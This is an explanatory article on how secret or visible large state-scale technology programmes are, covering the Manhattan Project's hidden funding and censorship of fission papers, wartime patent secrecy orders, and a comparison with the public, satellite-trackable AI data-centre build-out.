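# Secrecy and public visibility of large state-scale technology programmes

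## What it means for a large programme to be secret or visible

A state-scale technology programme is so large that usually only a government could pay for it. Governments have run some of these programmes in secret. The United States spent about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946 on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Other programmes have been public, such as Apollo, which landed American astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The current construction of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) is also public. Private companies pay for most of it and tell their shareholders how much they spend, and outside researchers map the sites from satellite images.

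Each of these programmes is partly secret and partly public. The secret Manhattan Project built whole towns in Tennessee and Washington State that people living nearby could easily see. AI companies announce their spending, but outsiders often cannot tell which company is using a given data centre. Describing how secret a programme is therefore requires specifying what its owner is hiding and from whom.

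### What an owner can hide, and from whom

The most an owner can hide is the programme's existence, so that outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about. An owner can also leave the buildings and staff in plain sight and hide their purpose. Many of the Manhattan Project's own employees did not know what they were working on until the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Or the owner can admit the programme and its purpose and hide only how the technology works. This was true of the American bomb from August 1945, when everyone learned that it existed and what it did, but almost nobody outside the project learned how to build one.

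A programme's technical content is easier to protect than its existence or purpose, because the owner only has to guard documents, laboratories and the people who understand the design. Hiding the programme's existence is much harder. The owner has to explain away every building, bulk purchase and professor's disappearance from public view that an outsider might notice, and one credible leak is enough to reveal the programme. An owner who hides only the purpose usually needs a cover story, which is a false but plausible public explanation of the site or the purchase.

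A large programme can be secret from or visible to the public, the legislature and rival states, which have different ways of finding out about it. Citizens can read newspapers, see things for themselves and, in some countries, use a legal right to request records. Legislators vote on budgets and can summon officials. Rival states have spies and satellites, and they read the newspapers too. An owner who wants to hide a programme from a rival therefore has to hide it from the public as well, but that doesn't guarantee the rival won't find out. By the end of the Second World War, Soviet intelligence had informants at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, while most of Congress still knew nothing of the project.

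The legal scholar David Pozen noted in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that everyone knows the American intelligence budget exists, many people know roughly what it covers, and members of Congress can look at the document itself. He also explains that an executive might prefer to leave legislators out because Congress does most of its work in public, through hearings and votes, and its parties have an incentive to expose each other's embarrassments. He therefore expects the best-hidden secrets of American government to be in the executive branch, above all in national security.

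### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen took his main distinction, between shallow and deep secrets, from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew it in 1988 for disputes between private parties. Suppose a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. If the employee knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she has no reason to start looking.

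The same holds between a government and its citizens. Unredacted (2010), a blog on government records, pointed out that people can hardly file a freedom-of-information request for a record they do not know exists. Deep secrets therefore escape even freedom-of-information laws.

Scheppele treated deep and shallow secrets as separate categories. Pozen objects that state secrets rarely fit either one, because a government and its public each consist of many people. He instead places secrets on a scale, measuring depth by how many people know that something is being withheld, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. At the deep end, a small group of similar officials hides a programme's existence from the public and from other officials, so nobody else can check or influence what the group does with it.

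How deep a secret is can depend more on what kind of people know it than on how many. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, they all have similar training and loyalties. If a few lawyers from the Justice Department, whose job is to enforce the laws against such killings, are also told, the plot may collapse. By this measure, a secret shared by thousands of people under one military command could be deeper than one shared by a hundred people across the army, the courts and Congress.

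Timing matters because disclosure is most useful while the decision is still open. Pozen would call an assassination plot a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately after the killing. The atomic bomb was a deep secret in this sense, because most Americans learned of it only after their government had used it.

The same secret can also be deep for one person and shallow for another. According to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who inquired about the project from asking questions or visiting the sites (cited in Deborah Stine's 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). The secret was shallow for these members, who knew that something was being kept from them, but it remained deep for colleagues who had never thought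 to ask.

Pozen uses the atomic bomb to show a weakness in the scheme. In 1943 everyone assumed that a country at war was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside physics could have guessed at a nuclear one. The secret therefore looks shallow if it is described as "a weapons programme" and deep if it is described as "a nuclear weapons programme". Pozen admits that he has no general rule for choosing the description. His working test is whether the facts already in public gave people meaningful notice of what their government was doing, and by that test the bomb was a deep secret. A covert government AI project (one whose existence the government tries to hide from other states) would raise the same difficulty today, because the idea of such a project would surprise few people, while its size or results might surprise nearly everyone.

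Sources disagree about whether deep secrecy does any good. Atomic Archive calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" for the Manhattan Project, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics and could count on money as long as the White House backed him. That freedom worries Pozen, who argues that officials who hear no outside criticism overlook facts and harden in their prejudices, even when their motives are good. He accepts that states need to keep some things from their enemies, but thinks this mostly justifies shallow secrets. Apollo is some evidence that a programme of this size can move fast without such freedom, since Congress openly agreed to fund the Moon landing in 1961 and it happened in 1969. But NASA, the American space agency, did not need to take an enemy by surprise.

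### The AI build-out next to the Manhattan Project and Apollo

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers in small steps until the model's output improves. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are far too many steps for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Companies therefore use AI chips, which do many calculations at once, and pack them closely together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre without AI. An AI data centre is a building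 or campus filled with such racks and their power and cooling equipment, and companies use it both to train models and to run them for customers. Its processing capacity is called compute. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2022. In late 2026 Epoch AI put the largest site by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

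The two older columns of the table below come from Stine's comparison. For AI, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 about their capital spending for the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a matching figure of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The share of national output comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

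| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $22 billion in total (2008 dollars) | $98 billion in total (2008 dollars) | $720–740 billion in 2026 alone (current dollars, four companies) |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% in the peak year | 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Duration | 5 fiscal years, 1942–1946 | 14 fiscal years, 1960–1973 | since about 2023, still growing |

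The AI column is the least precise. It includes purchases by the four companies that have nothing to do with AI, although most of the money does go to AI, according to a New York Times report that International Business Times relays in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. It also omits rented data centre buildings, which the companies renting them do not report as their own capital spending. The 1.4% overstates what the boom has added, because computing infrastructure already took about 0.7% of American output beforehand. The boom itself has added something like 0.7 points, which is a bit less than twice the peak share of either older programme, compared with three and a half times in the raw figures.

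Even so, by Fitzgerald's count the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the cost of the whole Apollo programme in 2008 dollars. Prices have not doubled since 2008, so inflation does not explain the whole difference.

Peak workforce would also belong in the table, but Stine compared funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal and type of customer, not staff. The AI build-out also has no single payroll to count. For one large site, the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI gives a figure of about 3,000 workers in July 2025.

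Funding sources also differ, and this directly affects secrecy. At their peaks the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%, so both had to get their funding through Congress. The companies don't need a vote because their money comes from revenue, lenders and shareholders, but the lenders and shareholders want to know where it is going.

### The traces a large programme leaves

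A trace is anything a programme leaves that outsiders can observe. Most of the examples below come from AI, because outsiders have recently put a lot of work into studying AI programmes' traces, but bomb and Moon rocket programmes leave many of the same kinds.

- Spending. Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their purchases of property and equipment every quarter, and anyone can read the filings. For a government programme the equivalent is a line in the budget, which legislators can often examine more closely than the public can.
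- Economic statistics. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, show how far a reader can get with official American data on data-centre construction and computer purchases. These too are open to everyone, but they are blurry, because AI has no line of its own in the national accounts. Epoch AI gets round this by extending the trend of 2015–2022 in computer spending and crediting AI with whatever lies above it.
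- Buildings. In *Methodology*, its guide to finding data centres, Epoch AI looks for fan-topped cooling units around a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by. Free satellite images show when a company clears the land, and anyone with a budget can buy sharper ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a similar analysis, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In 1943 the audience for such a trace was whoever lived nearby or could fly over.
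- Power use. The utility and the grid operator see it first. Some of it reaches the public, for instance when a grid operator announces large new customers.
- Permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the size of each generator. Local officials see it, and so does everyone else where the local government puts its files online.
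- Purchases. Suppliers know what they have sold and customs officers know what has crossed the border. Imports of AI chips into the United States also appear in the trade statistics.
- Hiring. Workers, their families and the nearest town notice a large site, and so do employers who lose staff to it. At Abilene the workers came from several organisations, which makes it hard to vet them all. The Manhattan Project, by Atomic Archive's account, resorted to subterfuge to get both its labour and its supplies.
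- Publications. Other specialists read them, in rival states as well as at home, and the same readers are the ones likely to notice when a group of productive scientists falls silent.

Nearly all of these traces show that a programme exists and how large it is, but they show much less about its purpose. Epoch AI can often estimate how much power a building draws without knowing which AI company rents the machines inside, because the contracts are frequently secret. Satellite images and permits reveal almost nothing about a programme's technical content.

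Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is "somewhat inapt", because a project on this scale is so much harder to hide. Scale alone does not explain the difference, since the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of national output and stayed hidden from most Americans. Outside observers are now better able to see large sites and recognise their purpose. A passer-by in wartime Tennessee saw a big factory, whereas an analyst with a satellite image and a few known examples for comparison can recognise an AI data centre by its chillers. Visibility also depends on who owns the project. Laws require company filings, permits and trade statistics, and a government could exempt its own project from those laws, but the project would still need land, electricity and a way to release heat.

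## 1939–1945: physicists stop publishing on fission, and patents are sealed

In early 1939 no government had an atomic bomb programme, so there were no sites or budgets to hide. The only trace of the subject was in physics journals. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found that uranium atoms can split when struck by neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's core. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also released new neutrons, those could split more atoms and release still more neutrons in a chain reaction. Physicists quickly saw that such a reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

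### Szilard's request and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York without a job, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that laboratories in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money and thought his mechanism for a chain reaction unworkable, which it was until fission was discovered.

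When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both of them wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and for Szilard meant assuming the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also working on fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling him that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. By Weart's account the letter was much weaker. Szilard wrote that perhaps steps should be taken, that nobody had reached a conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks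 passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Joliot-Curie would agree to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

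For a couple of weeks the plan nearly worked. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, that editors delay printing them, and that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agreed to the plan, as did Niels Bohr, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

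Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and said in a second cable that he would publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history released in August 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who used the French group's papers and later recollections, gives more reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle. His group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, was the idea of two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose funding for nuclear power, which they believed was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

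The American press made things worse when a news agency wrongly announced that a Washington laboratory had already made the French discovery. The neutrons that laboratory had seen came out seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but it did not change Joliot-Curie's mind.

### What the neutron counts told readers

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The Columbia group had estimated about two, and the true figure is about 2.5.

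The difference matters because many neutrons never split another atom. Some escape from the uranium, and other atoms absorb some of the rest. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them cause another fission, the reaction sustains itself only when ν × p is at least 1. With two neutrons per fission, half of them have to cause another fission, which is why the Columbia group thought a chain reaction was barely possible. With the French overestimate of 3.5, only 29% have to, compared with 40% at the true value, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was.

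Readers acted quickly on the French result. George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart is less sure about the Soviet Union, but thinks the result may also have prompted physicists there to write to their Academy of Sciences. By February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov was citing recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

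Weart may overstate what Szilard's plan could have achieved when he calls its failure disastrous. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a survey of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. Szilard could not have hidden that, but he might have kept the neutron counts out of print for some months, since by Weart's account only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing such experiments in early 1939.

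### How Breit's review worked

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard pressed the American government's small uranium committee to act on secrecy. He proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

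A few physicists had already withheld their work. Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* not to print his long paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. It could therefore serve as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. George Pegram, the senior administrator of the Columbia group, persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the result.

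In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. At Szilard's urging, he asked the journal to delay publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private favours into a system. He proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, as does the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The council set up a Reference Committee for all subjects of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. A paper on fission then went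 through these steps:

1. The author sent it to a journal in the usual way.
2. If there was any doubt about printing it, the editor sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through L. P. Eisenhart, who chaired the main committee.
3. Breit usually posted it to the other members of the subcommittee, who included Pegram, the chemist Harold Urey and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner.
4. The members commented on whether it should appear, and Breit told the editor what they had decided.
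5. The editor printed the harmless papers and held back the sensitive ones, which Breit planned to circulate to a limited number of researchers.

No law required authors to withhold their papers, so Breit had to offer them something in return. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and an author who held back a paper risked losing that credit to someone else. Breit told the editors that he expected the papers to be published eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit.

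*Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, in which Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and colleagues reported the discovery of plutonium, reached the *Physical Review* on 28 January 1941 and appeared in print in 1946. A note gave the original date and explained that the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the paper until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, so the five-year delay evidently did not deprive them of credit.

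Ending the voluntary censorship was awkward because nobody had clear authority to do it. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) draws on letters that Tate wrote in March 1946, when he wanted to print 18 withheld papers and letters. The president of the American Physical Society agreed with him but worried about "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, told Tate that he had no legal duty to consult anyone, but suggested he seek advice in case something in the papers violated the Espionage Act. The correspondence does not show whether Tate did so. Many of the withheld papers and letters appeared in the April issue.

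### The paper that got through

On 15 June 1940, before the review system was fully working, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced element 93, now called neptunium. This was the first step of the process in Turner's unpublished paper, since neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium. Any physicist thinking about bombs could work out the next step from the letter.

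McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with bombs. A system that relies on someone having doubts about a paper cannot catch this kind of mistake. According to Weart, scientists as far away as Britain protested, and he thinks the protests helped settle the argument in favour of censorship. France was also collapsing that month. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Within weeks Breit's group was reviewing all American work on fission.

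### Who noticed the silence

When scientists suddenly stop publishing, the gap is itself evidence of secrecy, and the Americans hardly hid it. TIME magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* printed their result. In 1942 Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he found that the articles on nuclear physics had disappeared, correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin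 to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, adds that Flyorov noticed in particular that nobody was citing his discovery.

This detail makes the inference much stronger. War work had taken most American physicists away from their usual research, so a general shortage of physics papers proved little. It was harder to explain why nobody in a leading field had responded to a result that should have interested everyone in it.

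Flyorov's letter did not start the Soviet bomb project by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the Soviet project, credits both intelligence reports and Soviet scientists for the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Even Scientific Russia ties Flyorov's recall from the front in 1943 to intelligence that confirmed his inference.

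German scientists could have noticed the same gap, and they had more reason to look, because several of the physicists who had gone silent had fled from German-controlled Europe. As far as the evidence shows, they concluded nothing from it. After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. When the news of Hiroshima came, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, suggested that some American "dilettante" was bluffing. Hahn did remark at Farm Hall that British and American journals had printed nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. Wellerstein takes this as hindsight. (It wasn't quite accurate either, given McMillan and Abelson's letter.)

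The Farm Hall transcripts are a difficult source because only an English translation survives, the scientists may have suspected there were microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran the other main German research group, said almost nothing. But separate evidence supports the same conclusion. In early 1945 German intelligence sent questions about American atomic work to a radio operator it believed was its own agent, but whom the FBI controlled. The questions were about heavy water, uranium metal and protection from radiation. Whoever wrote them seems not to have known that the Americans already had huge carbon-moderated reactors. Wellerstein concludes that if German intelligence had an inkling of the bomb project, it never told several of the leading scientists.

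Wellerstein suggests that arrogance was part of the reason the Germans did not find American silence suspicious. They thought they were ahead and expected the Allies to want their reactor research after the war. General Groves of the Manhattan Project seems to have worried more that silence would look suspicious. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says that in 1944 Groves chose to send Berlin a false report through captured German agents. His security staff wanted to say that nothing was going on. Groves preferred to report a small effort at certain universities by people who had nothing to do with the bomb, because he thought the Germans would find that more believable. Wellerstein replied that a better-organised reader would have wondered where Fermi was.

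The censorship probably protected technical content better than it hid American interest in fission. German scientists measured carbon for themselves, wrongly decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's withheld figure might have corrected their mistake, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the war, though this cannot be checked.

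### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent applications also contain technical detail, and Congress made secrecy compulsory for some of them. A law of 1 July 1940 let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders, which forbade inventors to disclose their inventions and suspended their patents. The economist Daniel Gross describes the process in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). A patent examiner who thought an invention related to national defence passed it to a special office, where technical staff from four war agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough to seal an application, but all four had to agree to unseal it. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison.

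The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. From 1942 to 1944, it sealed between a quarter and a third of applications in the category that included radar. It cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

Sealed patents were probably harder for outsiders to notice than missing papers, because patents normally took a couple of years to come out and total applications fell by nearly half during the war.

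Gross used government records to identify 8,475 sealed applications, about three quarters of the total, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. His comparison groups were 13,131 patents that officials had considered sealing but did not, and ordinary patents of the same type and year. A simple comparison would mislead because officials chose the more important inventions to seal, so Gross made use of the fact that most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day. An invention sealed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one sealed in 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy itself did harm, inventions sealed earlier should have suffered more, relative to others of their type and year.

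He measured later invention by counting how often later patents cited earlier ones. Among firms without contracts from the main wartime research agency, sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation. He found no such effect for the agency's contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The gap was clearest for citing patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work but did not permanently prevent it.

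Firms that had more of their patent applications sealed were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts.

The evidence on commercial use is more limited because it comes from one company. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from sealed patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Du Pont may have held back its own products, or it may have been unable to buy other firms' inventions. Customers may also have found substitutes elsewhere.

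Gross thinks the orders did keep technology out of public view. New words from the titles of sealed patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. Other wartime controls were ending then too, so the patent orders may not fully explain the delay. Word counts also can't show what foreign spies had learned.

The citation results also have weaknesses. American patents did not list citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-up work is missing. Firms that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross doubts this, because he would then expect large firms to have reacted most. He also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, because the cancellation of November 1945 did not apply to them. Fewer than 800 secrecy orders were still in force at the end of that year, and most covered nuclear energy.

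## 1942–1945: how the Manhattan Project was hidden, and from whom

By 1942 the American government was about to build factories for bomb material, which it could not hide just by withholding papers and sealing patents. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research for President Roosevelt, arranged for the Army to take over the work. According to Atomic Archive, the Army was chosen because the armed forces could provide security and the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. The Army called the programme the Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Metals, a name that revealed little about its purpose. In August 1942 it set up the Manhattan Engineer District, an office in New York City, to run the programme.

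### Paying for the bomb without a debate

At first the project's spending was too small to need hiding. In November 1939 a government committee recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide, and the Army and Navy then supplied $6,000, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush he could arrange money for the next stage from a special source. In the summer of 1942 an Army general told Colonel James Marshall, the Manhattan District's first head, that $90 million would be enough to develop four ways of making bomb material. Marshall was deeply sceptical, according to the Nuclear Museum.

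By December Bush's estimate was $400 million. He wrote to Roosevelt that defending such a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted in Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). Bush recommended that the President ask Congress in the spring for $315 million to spend at his own discretion. On 28 December Roosevelt authorised the full-scale plants.

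The Army paid for the Manhattan Project out of money that Congress had already voted for broader purposes. It first used the general budget of the Corps of Engineers, and later also drew on "Expediting Production", an account supervised by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson and meant to speed up the manufacture of weapons and supplies. This was a black budget, meaning public money whose purpose the government withholds from the public and from most legislators.

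The method worked while the project was a modest part of Army spending. By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year starting that July, and they decided that someone in Congress had to know why. The National Counterintelligence Center describes two meetings. At one, on 18 February, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The three congressmen promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

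In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the episode, describes the call in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before.

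Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under "Expediting Production" in a military spending bill. The committee report justified the account with a paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody asking about the account. One senator objected to a different provision, which he thought had nothing to do with military spending.

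Sources disagree about whether seven or eight legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction gives eight but names none of them, and Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. Seven is the better figure for the two briefings, because all seven names are known. The number of people in Congress who knew that a secret project existed was certainly higher.

### Truman and Engel ask questions

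In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February, Patterson described what he had told members of Congress about the project. When he asked for large sums, he told a House subcommittee in closed session that a secret project was the reason. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, he told another subcommittee that the project was under way at the President's direction and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several further questions.

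Budget devices could not hide the project's workforce, and legislators had also heard about the project from their constituents. Patterson pointed out that it employed 120,000 people, that the Army had struggled to recruit them, and that the sites had an air of mystery. Members of Congress were passing on stories of waste and expensive housing, and were growing impatient because they could get no official information.

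Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating waste in war spending, was among those who had noticed the project. His committee decided to visit the site near Pasco, Washington, where the Hanford reactors made plutonium. The War Department refused, and Stimson in effect asked Truman to trust him. Wellerstein, citing David McCullough's biography, reports that Truman nevertheless learned something of the project's aim and told a constituent. Truman learned the full story only after he became President in April 1945.

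Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who often inspected military sites at his own expense and asked about waste, was harder to put off. By Thomas's account, he realised that something unusual was going on at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, because the Army would not let him visit. About a year before the memorandum, Patterson had talked him out of a first attempt to visit.

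Engel tried again in February 1945, when Patterson and General Groves met him and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Engel said that his duty as a member of the Appropriations Committee was to find out what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson, the official in charge of the account, told them that the project was the Army's most secret and most important, and said that he himself did not know its nature.

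The House was due to debate the funding a few days later. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel to drop his objections on the House floor in return for a visit to some of the outer parts of the project. In May, Groves guided five members of the Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, around Oak Ridge for two days, and they came back ready to support the next budget. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, although Edmondson has learned to treat some of Groves's claims with caution.

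### Were Bush's reasons good enough?

Bush told Roosevelt that the project should avoid Congress because open hearings would give the secret away. Wellerstein finds another reason in Bush's other correspondence. Bush feared that any appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction or decide it was not worth the gamble. Wellerstein thinks he was probably right.

The second reason, that the committee might say no, is much harder to defend in a democracy. Closing a hearing so that Germany learns nothing protects a decision that has already been made, but avoiding a hearing for fear of refusal takes the decision away from the committee. The power to refuse money is one of Congress's main checks on a president. Wellerstein objects that fear of an enemy led officials to keep secrets from the bodies that were supposed to oversee them.

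The 1944 briefings only partly answer this objection. The leaders of both parties agreed to the spending, which was more congressional consent than Bush had proposed in 1942. But Roosevelt had authorised the plants almost fourteen months before the House leaders heard about them, so they could only decide whether to finish plants that were already half built. The executive branch also chose whom to tell. By the end, the project had cost more than five times Bush's estimate of $400 million, and there had been no public hearing on why.

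The evidence on whether Congress would have leaked is mixed. Truman talked to a constituent, and Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the briefed members with a reporter, who had apparently just heard about the hidden money. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter didn't write it. This somewhat supports Bush's fear, but it also shows that a leak to an American reporter did not have to become a story Germany could read.

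Engel's complaint suggests that the Army could have allowed more oversight than it did. He was asking about waste, mostly in ordinary construction. A list of what the Army had spent on roads and houses would have let Congress check for waste without learning what the factories made. The Army drew up such a list only when a congressman threatened an investigation.

### Hiding the purpose from the people doing the work

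The Army could not hide the project's existence from its own workers, so it relied on compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task. Under the Manhattan District's rules, employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Groves applied the policy regardless of rank, including to Army officers, government officials and members of Congress.

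The National Counterintelligence Center describes how the policy extended well beyond the laboratories:

- Engineers broke up the blueprints for the plants so that nobody could work out much about the whole from one part.
- Equipment orders required suppliers to make an item in one place and assemble it in another.
- Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could infer the use from the quantity.
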